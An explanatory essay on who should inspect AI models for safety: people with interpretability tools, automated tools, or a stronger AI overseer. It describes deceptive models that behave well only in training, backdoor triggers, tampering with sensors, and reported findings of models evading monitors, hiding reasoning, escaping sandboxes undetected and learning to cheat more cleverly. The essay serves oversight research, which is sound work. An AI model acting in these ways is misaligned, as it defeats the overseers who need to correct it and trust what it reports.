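# Who inspects an AI model: people, automated tools or a stronger AI overseer

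## What it means to inspect a model, and why behaviour is not enough

Model inspection means examining a trained AI model to find out whether it is safe to use. Developers already test their models by setting them tasks and reading the answers. Under many proposals for making advanced AI safe, someone would also look inside the model, at the numbers that produce its answers, to check that it is not deceiving its developers or pursuing a goal they never meant it to have. The proposals often don't specify who would do this. It could be a researcher with software tools, an automated system or a stronger AI.

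### What there is to inspect

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An algorithm rather than a person sets the weights during training. It runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output falls short of a target, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the output slightly better. This procedure is called gradient descent. When the finished network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to its output. The activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same.

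Training produces a program that no person designed. Chris Olah, a researcher who studies how neural networks compute, remarks in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that they classify images and translate text although nobody knows how to directly write a program that does these things. For Olah the obvious question is how they do it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that this question couldn't be answered, and he credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts. Such attempts grew into the field of interpretability.

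A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while an interpretability check also uses its weights and activations to judge whether the model is safe. The subject model is the model being examined, and the inspector is whoever or whatever examines and reports on it.

An inspector needs a standard to check a model against. "Safe" is too vague, and "does its job well" is too strict, since even a harmless model makes mistakes. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) uses a narrower standard from Paul Christiano, called acceptable behaviour. The standard should meet two requirements: developers should be fully satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, and requiring it to always behave acceptably should not make a hard training problem much harder. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting therefore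 count as acceptable, but catastrophes do not. For example, it is acceptable for a coding model to write a program full of bugs, but not to plant a hidden way into its owner's servers. This standard is hard to meet because ordinary training improves average performance, and a model with an excellent average can still behave disastrously in some cases.

The disaster safety researchers worry about most comes from a deceptive model, one that behaves well during training or testing in order to pursue a different goal later. Suppose a model has acquired its own goal and has worked out, from what it reads, that it is in training and what its trainers reward. If it acts on its goal, gradient descent will alter it. If it acts as the trainers wish, it keeps the goal. Its good behaviour is then a strategy for getting a high test score. Hubinger raises this as a possibility for models that approach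 human-level generality.

A model can also have the wrong goal without any deceit. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an undesired goal that happens to produce good results in training but bad ones in new situations. They show that this can happen even when the designers specified the reward correctly. For example, a cleaning robot might have only ever worked in houses where the bin stands next to the front door. It may have learnt to take rubbish either to the bin or to the door, and observers can't tell which by watching it in those houses.

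In an intermediate case, a model has no deceptive plan today but could form one if it had longer to think or learnt something new about its situation. Hubinger concludes that an overseer has to establish how the model would behave in all the circumstances it could meet in use, as well as how it behaves now.

### What a clean record is worth

Take the simplest kind of bad model, one that misbehaves at random and rarely. How much reassurance does a spotless record give? Hubinger treats this as a sampling problem. Let p be the probability that the model behaves acceptably at any one step, with p the same at every step and the steps independent of each other. Before seeing any evidence, regard every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). After n acceptable steps in a row, Bayes' rule gives p the density (n+1)pⁿ, which piles up close to 1. The chance that the next m steps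 are all acceptable is the average of pᵐ over that density, or (n+1)/(m+n+1). So the chance of at least one failure in m steps of deployment is

m/(m+n+1).

With a million acceptable steps in training and a thousand steps in deployment, this comes to about 0.1%. With a million of each, it comes to about 50%. If deployment runs ten times as long as training, it comes to 91%.

Hubinger concedes that the uniform prior is pessimistic, and anyone with independent grounds for thinking failures are rare may start from a less pessimistic one. Without such grounds, the record supports confidence only when n is far larger than m, which is hard to achieve for a widely used product. Continuing to train the model while people use it doesn't help, because the n steps differ from the m steps in that developers can recover from a failure in training, while some failures in deployment can't be repaired.

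The risk of irreparable harm is much lower if one failure is survivable. If ε is the chance of a single failure in deployment and it takes d failures to do irreparable harm, the chance of that harm is roughly εᵈ, or roughly εᵈ/mᵈ⁻¹ if the failures must be consecutive. For ε = 0.1%, m = 1,000 and d = 2, these chances are about one in a million and one in a billion. Hubinger obtained these approximations from numerical experiments and describes them as very rough, but the reduction in risk is so large that the roughness hardly matters.

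All of this assumes that training and deployment look alike, so that each step in deployment is a fresh draw from the same distribution as before. Under that assumption even a deceptive model can do little. Say it wants to misbehave at least once in deployment and cannot tell deployment from training. The best it can do is misbehave at random, with some small probability each time. It succeeds only if it gets through all n training steps and then slips at least once in the following m, which has probability pⁿ(1−pᵐ). That expression is largest when pᵐ = n/(m+n). A model that follows this plan and survives training therefore misbehaves in deployment with probability m/(m+n), almost exactly the figure for a model with no plan at all. (It could still do more damage than the figure suggests, by saving its lapses for the inputs that matter most.)

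So the estimate fails when the model can tell the two situations apart, which may be easy. A model that has read a lot of web text can often work out the date, so it could behave perfectly until it sees that the year is 2030.

### A trigger that is easy to check and hard to produce

A tester can fake the date, but not the trigger in Christiano's example, which Hubinger adopts. In that example, a model searches every input for a pair of numbers that multiply to RSA-2048. It behaves catastrophically if it finds them and impeccably otherwise. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest, the product of two large primes. A computer can multiply two such primes in an instant, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product in any reasonable time.

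The usual defence against hidden failures is adversarial training, in which a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, so that training can penalise the misbehaviour. This cannot work on this model because the adversary can't produce the input that triggers the failure, even if it understands exactly what the trigger is. But once somebody publishes the factors, people will eventually give them to the model.

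The trigger is still out of reach. 路老闆 (2026), in *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？* ("Has RSA-2048 been cracked?"), checked the official statements on 5 December 2026, after a week of rumours, and found that no government, company or research team had announced a break. The largest number from the contest factored so far has 896 bits. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher factored it in September with an AI model and idle graphics processors, and judges the 2048-bit number to be still beyond ordinary computers. Quantum computers are the likelier route. 路老闆 cites a 2025 estimate by Craig Gidney of Google that fewer than a million imperfect quantum bits could factor RSA-2048 within a week, down from 20 million in a 2019 estimate. No such machine exists yet, but the trend fits Hubinger's guess that someone will eventually publish the factors.

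In Hubinger's companion example, the trigger is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. In the RSA-2048 example, an adversary can prove that the dangerous input exists, because mathematicians know that the number has factors. In 2019, nobody could prove that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed. If the rules had required the adversary to show that its dangerous input was possible, the model would have passed.

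That is no longer so. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, produced at Anthropic with the company's model Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are correct. Anyone can now write the trigger down, though it is an unwieldy test input. A model that had carried this rule since 2019 would have passed every behavioural test for seven years and then encountered its trigger when the proof was released.

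Other triggers can take its place. SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits. Cryptographers strongly expect that some text yields all zeros, but nobody has proved it or found such a text.

Christiano has given a reason to think that an inspector who looks inside the model could do better. A model that responds to a trigger has to check for it on every input, including training inputs, which never contain it. The mechanism that does the checking is therefore present in the network during training, where an inspector could find it. An inspector who finds a part of the network that multiplies numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048 does not need to know the factors. The inspector could instead alter the activations so that the comparison comes out true, and then watch what the model does.

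This is a real advantage, but not a guarantee. The model could carry out the comparison in a scrambled form, and checking whether two circuits compute the same function in general takes a great deal of computation. Altering activations can also make a harmless model look hostile, because the model may contain a circuit that predicts how a hostile opponent would act, and the alteration may force that circuit to steer the model's behaviour. Hubinger proposes instead that the adversary only describe the dangerous situation ("an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048"). An overseer that can see the model's internals then estimates how the model would act in that situation, and training uses the estimate as a penalty.

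In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that AI systems must reject catastrophic options when they really have them, and that nobody can safely test this by giving them a real one. A test with a pretend option is safe, but a capable model may realise the option is fake. Carlsmith sorts the available tools into behavioural science (careful experiments on what models do) and transparency (access to what goes on inside them). Experiments can still rule out many bad models, but they are least useful against a model that can recognise an experiment.

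### Where the check stands

Every plan for training a safe model contains a training rationale, which is the reason to expect that training will produce the intended model rather than another model that scores equally well. In the example given in *Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story*, the intended model only makes predictions, using concepts that people can understand. The rationale is that training tends towards simple solutions, and that a plain predictor is the simplest way to predict the data. This may be true, but a scheming model that predicts equally well would look the same from the outside, so the rationale needs support from a check on the model's internals.

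Inspection can come after training, as an independent test. Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) puts this use first. Before releasing a model, the developers use every interpretability tool they have to see what it actually learnt. Olah compares this to a mulligan, a free second shot in golf. A pass is good evidence because nothing in the training pushed the model towards passing. The drawback is that developers find problems only after they have spent the money on training. The test can also easily lose its independence. If a developer responds to each failure by retraining with small changes until some model passes, the test has become a slow and expensive part of the training.

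The check can also supply a signal during training. In the predictor example, the developers use the signal only as an alarm, halting the run if they see any sign that the model is planning towards goals. A more ambitious version feeds the inspector's verdict into the training itself, so that gradient descent moves the weights away from whatever the inspector flags. This can correct a model early, before it is able to deceive anyone. But gradient descent can also improve the verdict by hiding a fault instead of removing it, which leaves the model with problems the inspector cannot see. When a reader raised this objection, Hubinger agreed that it was one of the main concerns, but answered that the check has to work only until the model becomes deceptive. Until then, the model is not trying to fool the inspector, and the danger is ordinary overfitting, which Hubinger thinks researchers can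 solve. This answer depends on the inspector catching the first steps towards deception every time, because a single miss leaves it checking a deceptive model that has already been trained to pass the same check.

Three kinds of inspector could examine a model. People can inspect it themselves, using interpretability tools that turn its weights and activations into something they can read. Automated tools and agents can take over much of this reading. For instance, a language model can answer plain questions about another model's activations, or an AI agent can run a whole audit alone. Amplification builds an overseer from the model being inspected, for example by letting a person consult many copies of the model while judging whether it is safe.

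The choice of inspector depends partly on when the model is checked. A team of people can spend weeks inspecting one finished model, but a check that steers training has to be repeated as the weights change, faster than people could do it by hand.

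## Does the inspector have to be as capable as the model?

An inspector who knows less than the model could see a problem without recognising it. This suggests that only a system at least as capable as the model can judge whether the model is safe. If so, people can't inspect the most advanced models on their own, and neither can much simpler tools.

### The argument that it does

Christiano calls the underlying difficulty the informed oversight problem. He had in mind an overseer that rewards an agent's actions one at a time during training, but an inspector who judges a whole model faces the same difficulty. In Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an agent A chooses an action y with true value U(y), and an overseer B gives it a reward B(y), which is B's estimate of that value. A earns the most reward by choosing actions that are good, unless it can foresee an error in B's estimate, in which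 case it can earn more by exploiting the error.

Making the overseer smarter than the agent doesn't solve this, because the overseer can still lack a particular fact that the agent knows. In an early example of Christiano's, the agent's job is to produce original art. If the agent copies an obscure painting, it knows that it has done so, but the overseer may never have seen the painting.

An agent can also interfere with the evidence. Suppose an AI system has to protect a computer network, and its owner rewards it whenever there is no sign of an attack. Disabling the alarms may be easier than stopping the attackers. An owner who watches every bit of traffic but doesn't understand what it does won't notice. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, so that a planner can choose actions whose results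 look good. Some actions look good only because they tamper with the cameras. The model may have used information about the tampering to predict the picture, but the people in charge see only the picture.

Training can give a model information its overseer lacks, because it picks up any pattern in the data that improves the model's results, including patterns nobody has noticed. An overseer with the same data may not find them all. If it rewards only actions it can explain, the developer gives up some good actions that work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and will have a less capable system than its competitors. If the overseer instead accepts whatever has worked before, it is again judging by results, which the model may be able to fake.

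The argument for a capable inspector then runs as follows:

1. Whether a model is safe can depend on facts that the model has picked up in training.
2. An inspector who lacks one of those facts may be unable to tell a harmful model from a harmless one.
3. A model with a goal of its own can exploit whatever the inspector doesn't know.
4. So the inspector has to know everything relevant that the model knows.
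5. Only a system at least as capable as the model can know all that.

It is unclear how much of a model's knowledge is relevant to its safety, and whether an inspector must be as capable as the model to uncover that knowledge.

### What it would take to know what the model knows

Christiano tries to define the full requirement in *Towards formalizing universality*, starting with what it means for a computation to believe something. If a system answers questions, its answers are its beliefs. Most computations don't answer questions, so he ascribes beliefs to them from their behaviour. For example, if a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number were not prime, it is reasonable to say that the program knows the number is prime. Different methods of ascribing beliefs will give different results for the same computation, and the inspector has to do at least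 as well as every reasonable method.

The next step is to say when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. It would be too much to ask that the inspector be more accurate on every question, since even learning a true fact moves some estimates the wrong way. Christiano's definition rests on trust instead. Write E for our own expectations, E₁ for the inspector's and E₂ for the model's. From our point of view, the inspector *epistemically dominates* the model if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

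E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

The inspector dominates the model if, whatever we learn about their beliefs, our estimate of X is the value we expect the inspector to give. For example, let X be 1 if a computer design contains a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose we learn that the inspector puts the chance of a backdoor at 2% and that the model's internal estimate is 90%. If the inspector dominates the model, our estimate is 2%, because we think the inspector has already taken account of any useful information the model has.

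No single inspector can dominate every computation, because some computations will always be more sophisticated than the inspector. Christiano therefore considers a family of inspectors, with one inspector, A[C], for each computation C. The family is *ascription universal* if A[C] dominates C for every C. He is mainly interested in inspectors only slightly more powerful than what they inspect, for instance when A[C]'s computing budget is a fixed multiple of C's.

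In a discussion below the post, Christiano says that if a model proposes a computer design with a working backdoor, such an inspector would know about the backdoor. He says the model might still get lucky by relying on an assumption that the inspector thinks is silly but that turns out to be true, though we would have no reason to expect this.

This assurance holds only for the person whose expectations E represents. Christiano notes that a debate judged by Alice can't count as universal for him unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. Similarly, engineers at Google may have good reason to trust an inspector while a user with different beliefs has none.

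The requirement is demanding because it covers knowledge that nobody can explain. For example, a computation might try simple programs until it finds one that labels a set of images correctly, then run that program on a new image. The program's success on the first set is a reason to trust it, even if no one understands it. The inspector therefore also has to know whatever the program implies about the new image.

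Christiano works through several cases of how an inspector with the same training data could catch up with the model. If the program reasons from axioms, the inspector can test how well the axioms predict the data, come to accept them, and follow the deductions. If the program simulates a room atom by atom, the inspector also has to find a translation from atoms to statements about the people in the room. The hardest case is reasoning that works but isn't backed by any argument a person could follow. Christiano's example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a table of numbers to maximize a quantity called the determinant, subject to certain constraints. One entry is the forecast. The others may encode further truths about the world, but the inspector has to work out what each stands for. Christiano hopes that finding the translation is not much harder than finding the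 program was, though he calls this part of his discussion speculative. Even if he is right, the inspector would need resources comparable to those used to train the model.

### Knowing more about one thing

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* argues that an inspector has to be more trustworthy than the model only on questions relevant to oversight, which are mostly about the model's internal structure. It doesn't have to be better than the model at chemistry or finance. Hubinger concludes that the inspector must know more *about the model* than the model does.

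This condition is much weaker than full domination, because being capable doesn't give a model knowledge of itself. A doctor can diagnose a much cleverer patient, because intelligence doesn't let patients see their own livers. The inspector also doesn't have to understand the whole mechanism, only which facts the model has learnt and how it uses them.

Even so, Hubinger describes the condition as somewhat difficult to satisfy, and questions about a model tend to depend on questions about the world. To estimate how likely a model is to misbehave in use, the inspector needs some idea of which situations will come up and how the model would act in each. Hubinger points out that a trigger can't affect when the model misbehaves if the model doesn't know about it or can't test for it, so the inspector can ignore such triggers. But the inspector must still know about every trigger the model could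 recognise, which means knowing what the model knows. Hubinger's proposed overseer is an amplified version of the model, so it should have this knowledge, but a person or a separate tool might not.

Similarly, in the backdoor example, an inspector may find the design inside the network but not recognise it as a backdoor. If the model also represents the design *as a trick*, the inspector can detect the trick without understanding the engineering. Otherwise, the inspector needs to understand computers about as well as the model does. The narrower condition is therefore easier to meet only if deception leaves signs that an inspector can read without being an expert in the subject.

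### Access that the model lacks

In an ordinary run, a model receives only its input, while an inspector with full access can read every weight and activation, run the model a thousand times from the same starting point with small changes, and alter the activations to see the effect. Hubinger lists what this access should ideally reveal: the facts a model relies on but doesn't state, the factors that most affect its decisions, its behaviour in situations that testers can't create, and the objective of any search it carries out.

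The inspector can also use the model's training history. Developers usually save copies of a model as it trains, and Hubinger suggests having an earlier, trusted copy look for where something went wrong. The earlier copy checks the version halfway between itself and the latest one, then keeps halving the remaining range. With a thousand saved versions, this takes about ten checks. The developers then retrain from just before the fault appeared, in a way that prevents it.

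In this scheme the inspector is less capable than the model it inspects. That is safe as long as the gap is too small for the newer model to deceive the older one, but nobody knows in advance how large a gap is too large. If a model's abilities jump suddenly, the older copy may examine the latest version, find nothing wrong, and never start the search.

A model's training history can also help an overseer identify a fault that is hard to find in the finished model. For example, a model might contain its own representation of what the overseer counts as unacceptable. It may use this representation to behave well, or to misbehave only when it predicts that the overseer won't notice. An overseer who can see how the representation developed has a better chance of telling which.

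An inspector can have complete access to a network and still understand very little of it. Christiano considers several practical designs for a universal inspector, including teams of people with interpretability tools and debaters who share weights and activations with the model throughout its training. He doesn't think any of them would plausibly be universal without an additional mechanism.

During training, the developer has a further advantage, because the developer sets the rewards. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes to make up for weak detection with heavy penalties. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who argued that a punishment should grow as it becomes less certain. Suppose that an act of misbehaviour earns g when it goes unnoticed, that the inspector notices it with probability p, and that the penalty is then L. On average the act earns

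(1−p)g − pL,

which is negative whenever L is greater than g(1−p)/p. If the inspector catches only one act in a hundred, any penalty above 99 times the gain is enough. In principle, then, even a very poor inspector can make misbehaviour unprofitable.

The scheme fails if the inspector never detects some kind of misbehaviour, since no penalty can make up for that. A more capable model is more likely to find such a kind. The penalty also deters only a model that knows an action is forbidden and expects to be penalised for it, so it doesn't deter a model that waits until training ends to misbehave. There is some evidence that penalties can backfire. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), an account of Christiano's 2026 lectures, reports that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

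### Refusing to approve what one can't understand

Hubinger points out that the overseer doesn't have to find what is wrong with a bad model. It can start out highly uncertain about every model and stay uncertain until the model is transparent enough that the overseer would see a fault if there were one. In the same way, a building inspector who can't see behind the walls can withhold a certificate without finding bad wiring.

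This makes the inspector's job much easier. A bad model now has to convince the inspector that it is good, because raising doubt isn't enough. An adversary who wants the model rejected needs to point to only one moderately plausible way it could fail, and if the model is opaque, that can be any danger the visible parts don't rule out. An inspector much less capable than the model could do this job safely.

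The inspector eventually has to approve a model, however, and staying uncertain doesn't help with that. There must be a competitive model that is not too hard to find and that the overseer can verify is acceptable with high confidence. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition of his proposal, and possibly much harder to meet than the rest. He expects an acceptable model to try to make itself transparent, but it may not succeed. A developer whose inspector rejects every competitive model will be under pressure to release one anyway.

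Hubinger sketches two kinds of model that an inspector might be able to approve. In the first, developers build the network in separate parts: a picture of the world, a procedure for searching through plans, and an objective. The inspector checks that the objective is right and that the other parts don't favour some values over others. This relies on a conjecture that the most competitive models work by coherent search towards a goal. In the second, the network is a plain predictor like the one in the training story. People would need a way to turn its predictions into useful actions, and Hubinger isn't sure the result would be competitive.

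In both sketches, the developers design the model for inspection from the start. How capable the inspector has to be therefore depends partly on how legible the model is. A weak inspector could do better with a very legible model than a strong inspector could with an opaque one.

### What happens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how much less effective an overseer is when it is less capable than the model it oversees. They set up four games between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Most of the 14 language models they used played both roles in all four games.

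They scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

so a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Each model has one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game. As a measure of general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, which reflect people's preferences between chatbots' answers. They could then see how fast skill in each role rises with general ability.

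| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks an answer after two debaters argue opposite sides | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
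| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly change | 9.4% |

These success rates for a gap of 400 points are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points. A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so a success rate of 51.7% is close to no oversight.

The code game looks worst for the Guards, because Houdinis gain more from greater ability. Stronger Houdinis did better because they more often produced backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard than those of weaker Houdinis. Even against the weakest Guards, the strongest Houdinis succeeded just over 50% of the time. Engels and colleagues add that these backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people.

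The success rates already assume that the overseers use the best available number of intermediate steps. At each step, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. For example, a Guard might start 400 points ahead of an equally capable Houdini in a game where each point of general ability adds one point to either player's rating. Against a Houdini that is 400 points more capable, the Guard wins half the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points gives the Guard a 76% chance at each step and a 58% chance of winning both. With three steps, the chance of winning them all falls to 56%, because every extra step is another chance to fail. In games that favour the Houdini when both players are equally capable, a single step seems to be best.

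A less capable Guard isn't always at a disadvantage. In a simple counting game that Engels and colleagues used as a trial, ratings stopped rising once models had found the perfect strategy. If inspection has a similar ceiling, an inspector who reaches it does no worse for being less capable than the model in other ways. The estimates for the four oversight games assume there is no ceiling.

None of the Guards could inspect the Houdini's internals. In the code game, they could read the program but had no access to the model that wrote it. The results therefore measure how much being weaker hurts an overseer that has no interpretability tools. The Houdinis were also ordinary models instructed to misbehave, and a model with a hostile goal of its own might act differently.

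In its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind also expects oversight to become harder as the gap widens. Engels and colleagues note that the framework includes the same stepwise scheme, which DeepMind calls bootstrapping.

More recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) described how oversight was likely to weaken. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

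The December report is about monitoring, which means observing a model in use without looking at its activations. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced AI agent review another agent's actions and the reasoning that agent writes down while planning them. Written reasoning helps with informed oversight because it can show the monitor which facts the model is using. It helps less if the model can do the hard thinking without writing it down.

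Models have become much better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI has learnt mental arithmetic and can dodge monitoring?") gives the report's figures. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested solved problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

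In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of attempts. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of runs overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

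A monitor as advanced as the model can still miss many violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) ("AI writes false justifications for its own answers") describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored the older GPT-6 Astra. The newer model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only a record of the older model's actions, and 51% when it could also read the older model's full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain why the monitor did worse or give the number of cases. A plausible written explanation may have made the violations look innocent, although in other studies reading a model's reasoning has helped monitors catch problems that its actions alone did not reveal. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. If so, the system closest to a model in ability could be a poor choice of inspector.

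## Human inspectors with interpretability tools

In the simplest proposal, people inspect the model. Developers train it, researchers look inside it before release, and the developers discard it if it fails the inspection. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) lists a plan of this kind first.

The plan starts with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The developers place the model among other agents in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation and accepting correction, hoping to copy the pressures that made humans cooperative. But the model can learn the right behaviour for the wrong reason. It might follow instructions only because doing so brings it resources, or it might cooperate with other agents but not with people, much as people might not cooperate with aliens.

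Once training ends, people use interpretability tools and adversarial training to search the model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. Hubinger thinks these checks could plausibly catch a model that has learnt a stand-in for the intended goal, like the cleaning robot that heads for the door instead of the bin. He thinks they are unlikely to catch a deceptive model, because it is very hard to build tools that still work when the model is trying to trick them. He would therefore run the checks during training, early enough to stop deception from developing.

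According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger's interpretation of many conversations with Olah, inspection gives developers a second chance to catch problems, but this too depends on the model not trying to deceive the tools. Olah would rather audit each system as developers build more capable ones than wait until just before release. He sees some appeal in using the tools during training, which he compares to asking students to show their working, but he tends to favour keeping them as an independent check.

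In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei turns this preference into working rules. Developers usually hold back some data, called a test set, to measure how well a model handles examples it hasn't trained on. Amodei proposes treating interpretability as the test set for a model's motives. He says developers should be very hesitant to train a production model on what the tools show, because the tools would then no longer be an independent check. They should also use the tools sparingly during a training run, because each change they make in response lets the test influence the training a little.

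### What people can see

Early researchers found single neurons, the small computing units of a network, that had a clear meaning. In one image model, a neuron that detects cars responds when other neurons detect wheels in the lower part of the picture. In language models, however, most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas, because the network packs in more concepts than it has neurons, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

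A sparse autoencoder can partly untangle a model's activations. It is a small network that learns to split them into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction in the activations that tends to stand for one recognisable concept, such as hedging or hesitating. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Researchers can check their interpretation of a feature by amplifying it. When they amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

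Inspectors can also follow a chain of features, called a circuit, through a model's calculation. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which combines with the one for "capital" to activate the one for Austin.

These are good explanations of particular steps, but they cover little of the model. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million features would be at most 3% of them. By 2025, when he made this estimate, researchers had traced only a few circuits by hand, and he expected there to be millions.

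Olah is unusually optimistic that people can close this gap. He thinks that with enough effort they could translate a network into readable code, even if they had to look at every neuron. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network.

Whether people could keep doing this depends on how interpretability changes as models grow. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports his guess that very simple models are easy to understand, somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to form clear concepts, and better models are clearer again. Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expects interpretability to decline again from around human level, when models begin to use concepts that are just as clear-cut but alien to people. Hubinger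 suspects that this decline comes from having a human reader, and that an amplified overseer might not have the same difficulty. Olah's comparison of image classifiers is weak evidence for a claim about models near human level.

### The auditing game

An inspector who can explain some of a model's features still doesn't know how often the tools would find a dangerous flaw. Olah wanted tools that catch problems reliably rather than by luck, and his team at OpenAI measured progress with an auditing game. One researcher alters a neural network, for instance so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the altered network and must work out exactly what changed. The second researcher may use interpretability tools but may not look at the cases the network gets wrong, because a few mislabelled images would reveal the change.

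In 2021 Hubinger worked out a version for language models, with three human players:

1. The judge writes a specification of how the model should behave. It can be as simple as completing text the way an average internet user would.
2. The attacker produces a model that violates the specification, usually by training an existing model further on chosen data or by editing its weights. The attacker tries to plant the worst violation that the auditor will miss.
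3. The auditor examines the model and describes how it departs from the specification.
4. The judge compares this description with what the attacker did and gives a score.

Only the auditor works with restricted information. The auditor knows the specification and can see the model's internals, but doesn't get the training data, the original model or any account of the changes. The attacker and the judge have all of this and also know the auditor's plans. An attacker who knows which tools the auditor will use can pick a flaw that those tools tend to miss. This makes the game harder for the auditor than an ordinary search for planted faults, and it makes a win more informative.

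Unlike Olah, Hubinger would start by letting the auditor run the model on any input. The auditor then has to show that interpretability tools add something to ordinary testing, and the attacker has to plant a flaw that testing won't expose. If this is too hard for attackers, the judge can limit the auditor's inputs. For example, the judge might allow only text from Reddit when the flaw appears only on other kinds of text.

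Two of Hubinger's imagined games show how the scoring works. In one, the attacker trains a model on media from one side of politics. The auditor gets a medium-low score for noticing that the model writes about politics too much but missing the slant. In the other, the attacker tries to remove every mention of transformer language models (the kind behind today's chatbots) from the training data. The auditor sees that the model does badly on Wikipedia's machine learning page, then asks more questions and finds that it can explain BERT, a well-known transformer, but not the word "transformer". The removal was incomplete, so the model differs from the one the attacker intended. The auditor gets a high score for describing the actual model correctly.

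### Understanding a part and missing nothing

A researcher can succeed by explaining one circuit well, even if the rest of the network remains unexplained, whereas an auditor who explains a hundred circuits still fails if they miss the planted flaw. Hubinger calls the researcher's partial understanding best-case transparency and the comprehensive understanding an auditor needs worst-case transparency.

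Hubinger made the distinction more precise in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). With best-case transparency, inspectors can answer questions about a chosen piece of the model, such as what a particular component does. With worst-case transparency, they can answer questions about the whole model, such as whether any part of it contains a certain piece of knowledge or a procedure for pursuing goals. Safety depends on the whole model, because inspectors who find one part harmless still don't know what the other parts do.

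A deceptive model makes the search harder still. It could avoid thinking about deception very often, or resolve to behave well until something very strange happens and only then reconsider. Hubinger points out that neither strategy requires the model to know how its activations encode its thoughts. Even if a human auditor's tools find every flaw in models that aren't trying to hide anything, the auditor can't rely on a clean result without knowing that the model being audited isn't hiding anything, which is what the audit was supposed to establish.

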